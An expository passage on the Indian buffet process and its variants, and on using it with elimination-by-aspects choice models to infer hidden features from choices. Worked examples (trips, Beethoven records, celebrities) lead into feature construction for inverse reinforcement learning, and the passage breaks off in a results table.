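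### Why the order of rows does not matter

When the order of the columns is ignored, the order of the rows does not affect the probability of the matrix, even though the process gives the first row only new features and later rows mostly reuse existing ones. A prior that favoured the first row would be a strange assumption about trips, since there is no reason to list Lisbon first.

The table above has a probability of 0.000054. With Lisbon first, the same features can also come out with A and B swapped, so the probability of getting these features in either order is 0.000108. If Vienna comes first instead, followed by Lisbon, Naples and Gdańsk, each trip introduces exactly one new feature. Only one column order is then possible, and multiplying the steps gives 0.000108 again.

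Griffiths and Ghahramani prove this in general. For $N$ rows, the probability of a table, ignoring column order, is

$$P([Z]) = \frac{e^{-\alpha H_N}}{\prod_h K_h!} \prod_{k=1}^{K_+} \frac{\alpha}{m_k\binom{N}{m_k}}$$

Here $K_+$ is the number of columns with at least one 1, $m_k$ is the number of rows that have feature $k$, and $K_h$ is the number of columns with pattern $h$. $H_N$ is the harmonic number $1 + 1/2 + \dots + 1/N$, and $\binom{N}{m_k}$ is the number of ways to choose $m_k$ rows out of $N$. Reordering the rows changes none of these quantities, so the rows are exchangeable. This follows from the finite model, in which every row is an independent draw from the same probabilities once the $\pi_k$ are fixed.

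Ignoring column order costs nothing in a linear reward, because adding up the features in a different order gives the same sum.

### How many features to expect

The order of the rows doesn't affect their joint distribution, so every row, like the first, has a Poisson($\alpha$) number of features. With $\alpha = 2$, a row has two features on average, no features with probability 0.14, and more than five with probability 0.02.

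The total number of features is the sum of the Poisson draws for new features, so it is Poisson with mean $\alpha H_N$. With $\alpha = 2$, the mean is about 4.2 for 4 rows and 10.4 for 100. On average, the hundredth row adds 0.02 features, and going from 100 to 200 rows adds about 1.4.

The formula also implies that the expected number of features belonging to exactly $m$ rows is $\alpha/m$, for any table with at least $m$ rows. For four trips and $\alpha = 2$, the expected numbers are two features belonging to a single trip, one shared by two trips, 0.67 shared by three, and 0.5 shared by all four, for a total of 4.2.

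A single $\alpha$ therefore controls both how many features each row has and how many there are in total. Ghahramani, Griffiths and Sollich (2006), in *Bayesian nonparametric latent feature models*, consider this undesirable and add a second parameter, $\beta$. Row $i$ takes an existing feature with probability $m/(\beta + i - 1)$ and adds Poisson($\alpha\beta/(\beta + i - 1)$) new ones. Each row still has $\alpha$ features on average, and $\beta = 1$ gives the original process. For 100 rows with $\alpha = 2$, the expected total is 4.0 features when $\beta = 0.2$ and 31.4 when $\beta = 5$. A lower $\beta$ suits options that have more features in common.

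### What "unbounded but sparse" claims

"Unbounded" means that the prior gives every finite number of features some probability. The prior probability of more than ten features for four trips is only 0.4 per cent, but strong enough data could still make that the most probable explanation. Any table with finitely many rows uses only finitely many columns, so the prior does not imply that a person has infinitely many values.

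The expected number of features grows with the number of rows, so more data raise it only if they add rows. If the rows are trips, a million choices among the same four trips leave the prior expectation at 4.2 features. Four rows also allow only 15 different nonzero columns. The process can produce the same column twice, as with "warm" and "by the sea" for the first three trips, but in a linear reward two identical columns act as one column with the sum of their weights.

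"Sparse" means that each row has few features compared with the number of columns. It does not describe how many features matter to the person. A traveller could give a large weight to every column, so a model needs a separate prior to encode the assumption that most weights are near zero.

The process also assumes that no feature would stay unique to one row if rows kept arriving. Each feature has a probability $\pi_k$ above zero, so it would almost surely appear again. This assumption fits a feature like "by the sea" but not one like "my grandmother lives there", which may apply to only one row.

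### What a row stands for

The mathematics is the same whatever the rows are, but the same table then makes different claims.

| A row is | A column is | $\alpha$ is the expected number of |
|---|---|---|
| An option | A property that some options share | Properties per option |
| A person | A preference that some people share | Preferences per person |
| An atomic feature | A composite feature built from atomic ones | Composites that each atomic feature enters |

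Görür and colleagues treat each option as a row. A new option, such as a film, can then introduce a new property, but the table does not describe how people differ. *Poisson Latent Feature Calculus for Generalized Indian Buffet Processes* (James, 2014) describes the rows as individuals and the columns as attributes or preferences that they share. The number of preferences then grows with the number of people, and more choices from the same person add no rows.

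Ghahramani and colleagues describe a 2007 model of film ratings, by Meeds and colleagues, that combines the two readings. It has one IBP table for films and another for viewers. A matrix of weights links the tables, so a viewer feature such as "likes horror movies" can raise the ratings of films with a certain feature.

In Choi and Kim's method, the rows are a fixed set of atomic features supplied by the designer, and each column is a composite feature, a logical combination of atomic ones. A one means that the row's atomic feature is part of the column's composite. The number of composites is open. For the 31 atomic features in their highway test, the expected number under a plain IBP with $\alpha = 2$ is about 8.

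Zhu, Chen and Xing (2012) use the table in two ways in *Bayesian Inference with Posterior Regularization and applications to Infinite Latent SVMs*. In one model, it lists the features of the items to be classified. In the other, it is a projection shared by several prediction tasks, which captures how the tasks are related. Knowing that a model "uses an IBP prior" is therefore not enough to tell what its features describe.

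### The Dirichlet process: one cluster per row

The Dirichlet process, an older nonparametric prior, also leaves the number of groups open, but it puts each row in exactly one cluster. Row $i$ joins an existing cluster of $m$ rows with probability $m/(i - 1 + \alpha)$ and starts a new one with probability $\alpha/(i - 1 + \alpha)$. This is the Chinese restaurant process, in which customers choose tables instead of dishes. The IBP's name was modeled on it.

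These probabilities add up to 1 because each row belongs to exactly one cluster. The IBP's probabilities do not have to, since each feature is a separate decision. Lisbon can share the feature of being by the sea with Naples and the feature of having a direct flight with Vienna. A clustering has to put Lisbon with one of them, with both, or on its own, and each option loses part of this pattern.

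Clusters can still represent combinations of features, but each combination needs its own cluster, so ten yes-or-no features can require up to 1,024 clusters. What a model learns about seaside trips with direct flights then doesn't carry over to seaside trips without them, unless a further assumption links the clusters. A Dirichlet process is the better choice when the rows fall into separate types, for example if travellers were either beach people or city people and never a mixture.

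### A large finite model with a penalty

A modeller could avoid the infinite limit by allowing, say, 100 columns and penalising unneeded ones. If the columns have the beta prior above, this is nearly the same as the infinite model. With $\alpha = 2$, the expected number of features per row is 1.96 instead of 2, and few datasets could reveal the difference.

The sparsity penalty from the previous section applies to the weights of columns whose entries are already known, and it depends on the size of the weight. The IBP instead penalizes the entries themselves. Adding a new column that $m$ of the $N$ rows share multiplies the table's prior probability by $\alpha/\left(m\binom{N}{m}\right)$, the column's factor in the formula for $P([Z])$. With 100 options and $\alpha = 2$, a feature belonging to one particular option multiplies the probability by 1/50, and a feature belonging to one particular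 pair multiplies it by 1/4,950. The data therefore have to be 4,950 times as probable with the pair's column as without it, averaged over its possible weights, before the two tables are equally plausible. The penalty is this large mostly because there are 4,950 possible pairs.

A penalised fit also returns one answer, while a posterior spreads its probability over many. The penalty set the commuter's weight on safety to exactly zero. A Bayesian model with an open set of features would keep some probability on explanations with a second feature. The commuter's data alone could not raise that probability, because one feature already predicts every choice. The modeller loses this advantage by reporting only the most probable table.

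### Assumptions that may not suit human values

Ghahramani and Griffiths chose the IBP's assumptions to make rows exchangeable and computation feasible. They did not base them on evidence about what people care about, and statisticians have since relaxed most of them.

**Few new features in large samples.** The total number of features grows with the logarithm of the number of rows, so going from 100 rows to 10,000 adds only about 9 features when $\alpha = 2$. This is much too slow if people have a long tail of unusual concerns. Teh and Görür (2009) proposed a three-parameter version, which *Bayesian analysis of product feature allocation models* (Ghilotti, Camerlenghi and Rigon, 2024) gives in full. It adds a discount $\sigma$ between 0 and 1. With the other parameters at their usual values, row $i$ takes an existing feature with probability $(m - \sigma)/i$ instead of $m/i$. Each row is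 therefore less likely to reuse existing features, especially rare ones, and tends to add more new ones to compensate. The total then grows roughly like $N^\sigma$.

| Rows | Expected features, IBP ($\alpha = 2$) | Expected features, power-law version ($\alpha = 2$, $\sigma = 0.5$) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4.2 | 5.8 |
| 100 | 10.4 | 41.3 |
| 10,000 | 19.6 | 447 |

If people draw on a limited stock of values, the total number of features should instead level off. Ghilotti and colleagues study models in which the number of possible features is finite but unknown. They build on a theorem by Battiston and colleagues, which shows that a broad class of priors over features consists entirely of mixtures of IBPs and mixtures of finite beta-Bernoulli models. A modeller using this class therefore chooses between an infinite and a finite stock of features before seeing the data, by picking one of these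 two families.

**With a fixed $\alpha$, the IBP's predictions do not depend on the features found so far.** If $\alpha$ is 2, the expected number of new features in row 101 is 2/101 whether the first 100 rows had 3 features or 30. *Extended feature allocation models* (Beraha, Camerlenghi and Ghilotti, 2025) shows which priors have this weakness. Treating $\alpha$ as unknown helps. With a gamma prior of mean 2 and variance 2, the posterior mean of $\alpha$ after 100 rows is 5.2 if they had 30 features and 0.8 if they had 3, so the expected number of new features changes in proportion. Even then, the forecast depends only on the number of features found so far, not on how many of them were rare.

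In the Indian buffet process (IBP), the number of features per row follows a Poisson distribution with mean $\alpha$. If rows are people and $\alpha = 2$, about 14 per cent of people are expected to have none of the preferences in the table. Doshi-Velez and Williamson (2015) point out in *Restricted Indian Buffet Processes* that the two- and three-parameter versions and most other variants also have Poisson counts. Their restricted IBP allows any distribution for the number of features per row, including exactly three for everyone. One way to construct it is to generate rows from an ordinary IBP and keep each one with a probability that depends on its number of features.

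The rejected rows still have to count towards the popularity of each feature, because otherwise the probability of a set of rows would depend on their order. Doshi-Velez and Williamson show this with an example in which every row has exactly one feature. With $\alpha = 2$, the probability that the second row repeats the first row's feature and the third has a new one is 0.125, while the probability of the same two rows in the opposite order is 0.15.

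The IBP treats features as independent, but real features can be correlated. Seaside trips tend to be warm, and people who care about animal welfare may be more likely to care about the environment. The posterior can contain features that overlap heavily if the data support it, but the model doesn't use the overlap to predict new rows. If two features both appear in the same 50 of 100 rows, the model's probability that the next row has both is about 0.25, although a value near 0.5 would fit the earlier rows better. *Spatially Dependent Indian Buffet Processes* (Sugasawa and Mochihashi, 2024) cites a multivariate probit version by Stolf and Dunson that allows correlated features.

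Beraha and colleagues address a related problem, which is that standard models ignore what each feature is. They attach a label to each feature, such as a position in space, and let labels cluster or repel each other. Repulsion could make a model less likely to infer the same value twice under slightly different descriptions. But they apply the method to genetic variants and to trees in a forest, where researchers observe the features directly. They suggest extending it to hidden features, which reward learning would require.

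Two beach resorts probably share more features than a resort and a ski lodge, but the ordinary IBP can't encode this because it treats rows as exchangeable. *The Phylogenetic Indian Buffet Process* (Miller, Griffiths and Jordan, 2012) instead places the rows, here trips, at the leaves of a known tree in which every path from root to leaf has length 1. Each feature starts out absent at the root and can switch on along any branch, after which every leaf below has it. If a feature has probability 0.5 for any single trip, and two trips share the first 0.8 of their path from the root, both have the feature with probability 0.44, compared with 0.25 for two trips that share no part of their path. If all branches meet only at the root, the model is the ordinary IBP.

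Sugasawa and Mochihashi use geographical distance instead of a tree, so that nearby rows tend to share features. Their model can predict the features of places with no data, and they apply it to dialects and tree species. It would suit a survey of people's values in which neighbours tend to agree. Both versions bring back some of the designer's influence, since a wrong tree or an irrelevant distance would push the model towards the wrong features.

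### Why inference is hard

Calculating the posterior exactly would require evaluating every possible table. A table with $N$ rows and $K_+$ columns can be filled in $2^{NK_+}$ ways, which is 65,536 for four trips and four features but about $10^{301}$ for 100 trips and ten features. The number of columns is also unknown.

The standard method is Gibbs sampling, a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo that redraws one unknown at a time given all the others. Exchangeability makes this simple, because the sampler can treat any row as the last. If $m$ of the other rows have a feature, the prior probability that this row has it is $m/N$. In the table of four trips, the other three all have feature A, so the prior probability for Vienna is 3/4. If the data are one-tenth as probable when Vienna has A as when it doesn't, the odds fall from 3 to 0.3, and the sampler gives Vienna the feature with probability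 0.23. After going through the existing features, the sampler may add new ones, whose number has a Poisson($\alpha/N$) prior, and it drops any column left empty.

Ghahramani and colleagues tested such a sampler on 100 simulated 36-pixel images, each a sum of up to four shapes plus a lot of noise. The sampler started with one feature and stabilised after about 100 rounds, and the four most common features it found matched the four shapes. This was a favourable test, because each image provides 36 noisy measurements of its features, while a choice between two trips shows only which one was preferred.

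Changing one entry at a time can also leave a sampler stuck. Suppose it has merged "warm" and "by the sea" into one column. Separating them requires changing many entries, and the intermediate tables may fit the data worse than the table at the start or the end. The film model by Meeds and colleagues therefore includes moves that split or merge whole features. Sugasawa and Mochihashi cap the number of columns in their sampler and, when the cap is small, redraw all of a row's features together.

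Limiting the number of columns need not distort the results much. If the columns are sorted from most to least probable, their average probabilities with $\alpha = 2$ are 2/3, 4/9, 8/27 and so on. Cutting the table off after 20 columns loses 0.0006 features per row on average.

To handle larger datasets, Reed and Ghahramani (2013), in *Scaling the Indian Buffet Process via Submodular Maximization*, searched for a single good table instead of sampling. Their algorithm takes one row at a time and adds or removes whichever feature improves the fit, after subtracting a penalty for the number of features. Its running time grows linearly with the amount of data. For each row, it is guaranteed to achieve about a third of the possible improvement over the worst choice of features. In simulations with up to 12 features, it came within 5 per cent of the best possible score more than 99.9 per cent of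 the time. However, the guarantee does not extend to the whole table, and the user has to set a maximum number of features. The method also discards the uncertainty about individual entries, which makes it similar to a penalised finite model.

Reed and Ghahramani's shortcut requires data, such as pixel intensities, that are a sum of non-negative feature effects plus Gaussian noise. Choices do not have this form. A sampler for choices has to infer the weights along with the table, and a sampler for behaviour may have to solve a planning problem each time it evaluates a change to an entry.

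## Inferring unknown features from choices

In 2006, Görür and colleagues built a sampler for choices. They connected features with choices using elimination by aspects (EBA), which Tversky introduced in *Elimination by aspects* (1972). They preferred EBA to the Bradley-Terry-Luce (BTL) model because BTL predicts poorly when some options resemble each other more than others do.

### Choosing by elimination

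An aspect is a yes-or-no feature, and each aspect has a positive weight. In Tversky's model, a person chooses from a set of options as follows:

1. Take the aspects that some of the remaining options have and others lack.
2. Pick one of these aspects at random, with probability proportional to its weight.
3. Drop every option that lacks it, and repeat until one option remains.

In *Error Theory for Elimination by Aspects*, Kohli and Jedidi (2015) apply these steps to an example by the economist Gérard Debreu. A customer can buy either of two equally good recordings of the same Beethoven symphony, or a recording of a Debussy suite. Suppose the aspect "Beethoven" has a weight of 1.2, "Debussy" has a weight of 1, and each Beethoven recording's orchestra, an aspect unique to that recording, has a weight of 0.01. The customer picks "Debussy" first with probability 1/2.22, or 0.45, and buys that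 record. Otherwise the customer nearly always picks "Beethoven" first, drops the Debussy, and chooses between the two Beethoven recordings by their orchestras.

| Records on sale | Beethoven, first recording | Beethoven, second recording | Debussy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One Beethoven, either model | 0.55 | – | 0.45 |
| Both Beethovens, EBA | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.45 |
| Both Beethovens, BTL | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.29 |

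Under EBA, the second recording takes half of the first one's buyers and almost none of the Debussy's, so the first recording goes from being more popular than the Debussy to being less popular. BTL cannot produce this reversal, because it keeps the odds between the first recording and the Debussy at 1.21 to 1 whatever else is on sale. It therefore predicts that over a third of the Debussy's buyers switch to Beethoven when a second orchestra's recording of the symphony goes on sale.

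EBA does keep one restriction, regularity, which means that adding an option can never make another more likely to be chosen. Rieskamp, Busemeyer and Mellers (2006), in *Extending the Bounds of Rationality*, point out that regularity and independence from irrelevant alternatives are logically unconnected, so a model can drop one and keep the other. If adding a new record to the shelf increased sales of an old one, that would be evidence against both EBA and BTL.

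EBA's weights also mean something different from those in a linear reward. Kohli and Jedidi prove that EBA gives the same choice probabilities as a person who ranks the aspects afresh on each occasion and then applies them strictly in that order. Each aspect's position depends on its weight plus random variation, so a large weight makes an aspect likely to come early and settle the choice, whereas in a linear reward it adds a large amount that other features can outweigh.

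Elimination is also easier than adding up every feature. According to Exploring Economics' *The quirks of human decisions*, people cannot feasibly base a complex choice on a weighted average of every component, and psychologists have long modelled them as comparing options one attribute at a time.

### Only unshared features count

With two options, the first aspect the person picks settles the choice. Let $f_{ik}$ be 1 if option $i$ has feature $k$ and 0 if it does not, and let $w_k$ be the feature's weight. The probability of choosing $i$ over $j$ is

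$$p_{ij} = \frac{\sum_k w_k f_{ik}(1-f_{jk})}{\sum_k w_k f_{ik}(1-f_{jk}) + \sum_k w_k f_{jk}(1-f_{ik})}$$

The numerator is the sum of the weights of the features that $i$ has and $j$ lacks, and the denominator is that sum plus the weights of the features that $j$ has and $i$ lacks. The psychologist Frank Restle proposed this formula for pairs in 1961.

Features that both options share cancel in BTL with a linear reward, as they do in EBA. But BTL then uses the difference between the two remaining total weights, while EBA uses their ratio. Shared features therefore still affect choices indirectly in EBA, because removing the same weight from two unequal totals changes their ratio but not their difference.

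| Weight of the features they share | EBA probability of choosing the first | BTL with a linear reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3/5 = 0.60 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 2/3 = 0.67 | 0.73 |
| 1.5 | 1.5/2 = 0.75 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 1/1 = 1 | 0.73 |

A given advantage becomes more decisive as the options share more features. In the last row, the first option has all of the second's features and something extra, so a person following EBA always chooses it. If no two options share any features, EBA becomes BTL, with each option's total weight equal to $e^r$.

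### Paris and Rome

Tversky's best-known example involves four trips. One travel agency offers Paris and Rome, and another offers the same two trips with a small bonus. The traveller likes both cities equally. Görür and colleagues give each city a weight of $w$ and the bonus $0.01w$. The table shows the probabilities the formula gives when $w = 1$. It also shows those of the BTL model that fits them best if the traveller faces every pair equally often.

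| Choice | EBA | Best BTL fit |
|---|---|---|
| Paris with bonus over Paris | 0.01/0.01 = 1 | 0.751 |
| Paris with bonus over Rome | 1.01/2.01 = 0.502 | 0.751 |
| Paris over Rome | 1/2 = 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Paris with bonus over Rome with bonus | 1/2 = 0.5 | 0.5 |

The two remaining pairs swap the cities in the first two rows. Görür and colleagues' table has 0.52 instead of 0.502, but 0.52 does not follow from the bonus they describe. Solving $(1+b)/(2+b) = 0.52$ gives a bonus of about 0.08 of a trip.

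EBA's probabilities are sensible here. Nobody turns down a free bonus when the trip is otherwise the same, but a small bonus hardly affects a choice between two cities. BTL has to give Paris with the bonus the same probability against Rome as against Paris without the bonus, because Paris and Rome have the same reward. Supplying the right features does not change this. In a linear reward, the bonus adds 0.01 whatever the alternative is, so BTL still predicts 0.502 for Paris with the bonus against Paris without it.

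Changing the formula that turns rewards into probabilities would not solve the problem if each trip still has only one reward. Such models satisfy strong stochastic transitivity: if people choose A over B at least half the time and B over C at least half the time, they must choose A over C at least as often as the more frequent of those two choices. People always choose Paris with the bonus over Paris alone, and they choose Paris over Rome half the time, so under these models they would always have to choose Paris with the bonus over Rome. Rieskamp and colleagues note that strong stochastic transitivity is equivalent to independence from irrelevant alternatives.

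Carroll and De Soete, in *Spatial and Discrete Modeling of Pairwise Preferences*, argue that a realistic model should imply only moderate stochastic transitivity. This requires A to beat C at least as often as A beats B or B beats C, whichever happens less often. Here that means at least half the time, so EBA's 0.502 satisfies the requirement.

### A prior over the features

To use EBA, a researcher has to know which aspects each option has. Görür and colleagues treat these as unknown. In their model, each option is a row of the Indian buffet process (IBP) table:

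$$F \sim \text{IBP}(\alpha), \qquad w_k \sim \text{Gamma}(1,1), \qquad \alpha \sim \text{Gamma}(1,1)$$

$F$ is the table of ones and zeros. Gamma(1,1) allows only positive numbers, has a mean of 1, and makes larger values steadily less likely. Because no weight can be negative, the model cannot directly represent a feature that people dislike. If travellers avoid stopovers, $F$ needs a "no stopover" column that the direct trips share.

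The data are counts. If people compare $i$ and $j$ a total of $n$ times, the number of times they choose $i$ follows a binomial distribution with $n$ trials and probability

$$\tilde p_{ij} = (1-\epsilon)\,p_{ij} + \frac{\epsilon}{2}$$

where $\epsilon$ (epsilon) is a lapse rate. It covers choices that people make by mistake or without paying attention, and Görür and colleagues set it to 0.01. Without it, a single traveller who ticked the wrong box and turned down the free bonus would reduce the likelihood of the true table to zero. With it, that mistake has a probability of 0.005.

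### The sampler, step by step

The sampler starts with random features, weights and $\alpha$. In each round, it runs the first two steps below for each option in turn, then runs the last two once.

1. **Shared features.** For each feature that at least one other option has, the sampler redraws whether this option has it too, combining the usual IBP prior with the likelihood of the choices under each answer.
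2. **Features of this option alone.** The sampler sets up $K^*$ slots, each with a weight. Features that only this option has keep their current weights, and the empty slots get new weights drawn from the gamma prior. The sampler then calculates the posterior probability of every way of switching the slots on and off, and draws one combination.
3. **Weights.** For each feature, the sampler proposes a new weight from a gamma distribution centred on the current one and accepts or rejects it by the Metropolis-Hastings rule. Görür and colleagues adjust the size of the changes so that the sampler accepts about half of them.
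4. **Concentration parameter.** The sampler draws $\alpha$ from a gamma distribution with mean $(1 + K_+)/(1 + H_N)$, where $K_+$ is the number of features in use and $H_N$ is the harmonic number from the IBP formula. With five features and four trips, the mean is 1.95.

The second step was the new contribution. Earlier IBP samplers worked with models that had a formula for averaging over all possible weights of a new feature, so the sampler could add or reject the feature before giving it a weight. EBA with gamma weights has no such formula. The slots, which Görür and colleagues call auxiliary variables, instead give the sampler a few specific weights to try.

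Each slot is on with prior probability $(\alpha/K^*)/(N + \alpha/K^*)$, where $N$ is the number of options. For four trips, $\alpha = 2$ and five slots, this is 0.09, so an option is expected to have 0.45 features of its own. Adding slots would bring this number closer to the exact IBP value of 0.5. But $K^*$ slots have $2^{K^*}$ on-off combinations, and the sampler must evaluate the likelihood of each one for every option in every round. Five slots require 32 evaluations, and twenty require over a million. Görür and colleagues used five and acknowledge that they had not yet measured how much the truncation affects the results.

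The total number of features can exceed five despite the limit. In later rounds, the first step can give other options a feature that began with only one option, which frees that feature's slot for a new one.

### One fixed feature per option

The sampler sometimes got stuck because changing a single entry can greatly reduce the likelihood. Suppose it has the right table for the four trips, and travellers chose Paris and Rome 50 times each. If the sampler also gave Rome the feature "Paris", Rome would have all of Paris's features plus its own. The model would then predict that travellers always choose Rome, apart from lapses, and the likelihood of those 100 choices would fall by a factor of about $10^{85}$. The sampler is right to reject this change, but when it starts from a wrong table, drops of this size can also block every way of reaching the right table one entry at a time.

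Görür and colleagues therefore gave each option one fixed feature that no other option can have. The sampler updates the weights of these features but never removes the features themselves. No option can then have all of another's features, so one changed entry is less likely to push a choice probability to 0 or 1. If Paris and Rome each had a fixed feature with a weight of 0.5, the same change would raise Rome's probability only to about 0.75, and the likelihood would fall by a factor of about a million. The fixed features also prevent the formula from becoming zero divided by zero when two options otherwise have identical rows.

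With only the fixed features, the model is a BTL model. The full model adds further features, whose number is not set in advance. If a fixed feature is not needed, fitting the model to the data can bring its weight close to zero.

### Recovering the simulated trips

In the first experiment, Görür and colleagues tested whether the sampler could find features they had put into the data. They simulated 100 choices for each of the six pairs of trips and gave the sampler only the counts.

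In the reported run, the sampler settled quickly. It found features shared only by the two Paris trips and features shared only by the two Rome trips. The fixed features of the plain Paris and Rome trips had weights very close to zero, as they should. But the sampler represented the bonus as two separate features with similar weights, one for each trip that includes it. This doesn't change any choice probability. Paris with the bonus is still chosen over Rome with probability 1.01/2.01, and the two bonus trips are still equally likely to be chosen over each other.

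The data came from the model the sampler assumes, so the experiment shows that the method can work when people choose by EBA. It was an easy case, with only four options and two strong shared features. The discrepancy between 0.502 and 0.52 hardly affects the experiment, because an estimate of a probability near one half from 100 choices has a standard error of 0.05. Almost all the evidence for the bonus comes from the pairs with the same city.

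### Nine celebrities

The second experiment used real people's choices from a 1971 study by the psychologists Rumelhart and Greeno. Participants chose which of two celebrities they would rather talk to for an hour. The nine celebrities were three politicians, three athletes and three film stars, which makes 36 pairs. Rumelhart and Greeno expected people to see celebrities with the same profession as similar. BTL was already known to fit the results badly.

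Görür and colleagues left out each pair in turn, fitted several models to the other 35, and predicted the choices for the missing pair. One model was a hand-built tree with 12 features, one for each celebrity and one for each profession. Two others inferred their features but had a fixed number, 12 or 15. The scores are negative log likelihoods averaged over the 36 pairs, so lower is better. The last column shows how much of the possible improvement over guessing each model achieved.

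| Model | Average negative log likelihood | Share of possible improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Always predicts 0.5 | 17.57 | 0% |
| BTL | 4.66 | 88% |
| EBA, 12 inferred features | 4.50 | 89% |
| EBA, 15 inferred features | 4.31 | 90% |
| EBA, hand-built tree | 3.95 | 93% |
| EBA, infinite model | 3.92 | 93% |
| Observed choice rates (best possible) | 2.89 | 100% |

The infinite model did as well as the tree without any information about who was a politician and who was an athlete. This is the main result in its favour, since for most choices nobody knows the right tree in advance. Its lead of 0.03 over the tree is too small to mean much with 36 pairs from one study, and each model did better than the other on some pairs. Its advantage over BTL is more convincing, since BTL had the lower likelihood on 26 of the 36 pairs and failed completely on a few. Still, BTL achieved 88 per cent of the possible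 improvement with only one number per celebrity.

Görür and colleagues could not see the tree in the features that the infinite model inferred. The model used between 30 and 50 features on average, depending on which pair was left out, whereas the expected number under the prior is about three in addition to the fixed nine. Each fit had only 35 observed choice rates, so the model often had more features than choice rates. Averaging over many sampled tables can still give good predictions, but no single column is very reliable. Görür and colleagues suggest using the samples to predict choices, judge how similar two options are, and group or rank options, none of which requires naming a column.

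Görür and colleagues also argue that the weaker results with 12 and 15 features show the value of a nonparametric prior, since nobody could have known in advance that so many features would be necessary. But the tree has only 12 features and predicts almost as well as the infinite model, so 12 features are enough if they are the right ones. The smaller models had trouble finding the right features from 35 choice rates. A finite model with 50 or 100 features would have been a better test of whether the infinite prior matters, but they do not report one.

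The experiment also doesn't show that people choose by elimination. With two options there is only one elimination to make, so choices between pairs cannot show whether people go through several stages. Carroll and De Soete illustrate three other families of models on the same celebrity data, all of which allow for similarity. As the title of their work indicates, some models of this kind are spatial, which means they place the options at points in a space and have no list of aspects.

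### One undecided person or two kinds of people

The celebrity data also pool the answers of many participants. Görür and colleagues report their scores both per pair and per choice, which together imply about 234 choices for each pair. Pooling is another possible explanation for the failure of BTL.

Suppose half of all travellers much prefer Paris and the other half much prefer Rome. Each has a linear reward with a weight of 20 on the favourite city and 5 on the bonus, and chooses according to BTL. Each traveller chooses Paris with the bonus over Paris alone with probability 0.993. When the alternative is Rome, almost every Paris lover and almost no Rome lover chooses Paris with the bonus, so about half of all travellers do. The pooled choices look like Tversky's example even though BTL describes every traveller.

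Asking the same people repeatedly would distinguish the two explanations. An undecided traveller would alternate between the cities, while a Paris lover would keep choosing Paris.

Much of the later nonparametric work in marketing and econometrics focuses on such differences between people. Krueger, Vij and Rashidi (2018), in *A Dirichlet Process Mixture Model of Discrete Choice*, assign each person to a group whose members have the same weights. A Dirichlet process prior leaves the number of groups open, so the analyst does not have to fit and compare models with different numbers of groups. Krueger and colleagues trace similar models in consumer research back to 2004.

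In a study of motorists' route choices, their model fitted the data and predicted new choices better than a model with a fixed number of groups. It also outperformed standard models in which the weights vary continuously from person to person. But the analyst has to supply the attributes of each route. A model like this could identify the two kinds of travellers from columns for Paris, Rome and the bonus, but it could not infer that the bonus matters if the data had no column for it.

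### What people consider

People may also fail to choose an option because they never considered it. Suppose that shoppers who consider a new cereal choose it over their usual one with probability 0.73, which under BTL means its reward is 1 higher than the usual cereal's. If only 30 per cent of shoppers consider it, its share of sales is 0.22. A BTL model that assumes everyone considers both cereals would assign the new one a reward 1.27 lower than the usual one's, even though most shoppers would choose it if they considered it.

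In *Scalable Estimation of Multinomial Response Models with Random Consideration Sets*, Chib and Shimizu (2025) infer which options each person considers and apply their method to weekly purchases of 101 cereal brands. There are about $2.5 \times 10^{30}$ possible consideration sets, so the model cannot give each one its own probability. A common shortcut is to assume that a shopper considers each brand independently of the others, but someone who considers one children's cereal is more likely to consider another.

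Chib and Shimizu combine several independent models. The probability of a consideration set $c$ is

$$\pi_c = \sum_h \omega_h \prod_{j \in c} q_{hj} \prod_{j \notin c} (1 - q_{hj})$$

where $\omega_h$ (omega) is the share of component $h$ and $q_{hj}$ is the probability that a shopper in that component considers brand $j$. For example, suppose that half of all shoppers consider each of two children's cereals with probability 0.9 and the other half with probability 0.1. The probability that a random shopper considers both is $0.5 \times 0.81 + 0.5 \times 0.01 = 0.41$. A single independent model with the same average of 0.5 for each cereal would give 0.25. With enough components, the formula can represent any distribution over consideration sets, and a Dirichlet process prior leaves their number open. Three components for 101 brands require only 305 numbers.

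The purchases also narrow the search, because a shopper must have considered every brand they bought. This inference assumes that consideration sets stay the same over time and do not depend on factors such as price. Chib and Shimizu regard constancy over time as a mild assumption, but a shopper who notices a brand only when it is on sale would violate it.

They prove that, under certain conditions, the model's choice probabilities converge to the true ones as the number of shoppers grows. To recover the weights as well, they need further conditions, including enough purchases per shopper and no random variation in tastes between shoppers. So even in this model, good predictions are easier to guarantee than a correct account of what people want.

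### EBA after 2006

EBA is still rarely used in practice. Görür and colleagues blame the difficulty of finding the aspects. Kohli and Jedidi suggest two other reasons: the model had no theory of random error, and it seemed too far from the dominant assumption in choice research that people maximise utility.

Their proof addresses both. A person who ranks aspects by a random utility and eliminates options in that order maximises utility when choosing the next aspect, but not when weighing up whole options. They show that EBA belongs to the same family as the logit models economists already use, so researchers can estimate its weights by adapting standard software and can let the weights differ between people. They count Görür and colleagues' sampler and a 2006 model by Gilbride and Allenby as the nonparametric approaches to estimating EBA.

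Kohli and Jedidi's own method starts with a list of aspects, such as a colour or a price below some cut-off. The cereal model also infers a binary table with a row for each shopper, but its columns are the 101 brands, so the meaning of each column is known.

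## Inferring reward features from behaviour

Inferring features from behaviour is harder than inferring them from paired choices, because each change to the feature table can require solving a new planning problem. Most researchers in inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) have therefore had a designer define the basic features as simple properties of each state. The algorithm then learns which ones matter and how they combine.

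### Conjunctions from a regression tree

Levine, Popović and Koltun (2010), in *Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a method called FIRL. It starts with a large collection of yes-or-no features and alternates between two steps:

1. Find a reward for every state that makes the expert's actions optimal and stays as close as possible to what the current features can express. This is a quadratic program, a type of optimisation problem with standard solution methods.
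2. Fit a regression tree to that reward. The tree splits the states on one yes-or-no feature at a time, and each leaf becomes a new feature.

The driver from the opening section likes speed but slows down near police vehicles. The tree can split the states on "fast" and then split the fast ones on "near police". This gives three leaves, "slow", "fast and near police" and "fast and not near police", and one weight per leaf is enough to express the reward.

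Levine and colleagues tested FIRL on a simulated highway with many irrelevant features. One of their experts drove fast but avoided speeding in the right lane.

| Method | Actions predicted wrongly | Average speed |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0% | 2.41 |
| FIRL | 22.9% | 2.31 |
| MMPBoost, starting from one relevant feature | 24.1% | 2.41 |
| MMPBoost, starting from all features | 27.2% | 1.07 |
| Abbeel and Ng | 38.6% | 1.05 |
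| Random baseline | 42.7% | 1.05 |

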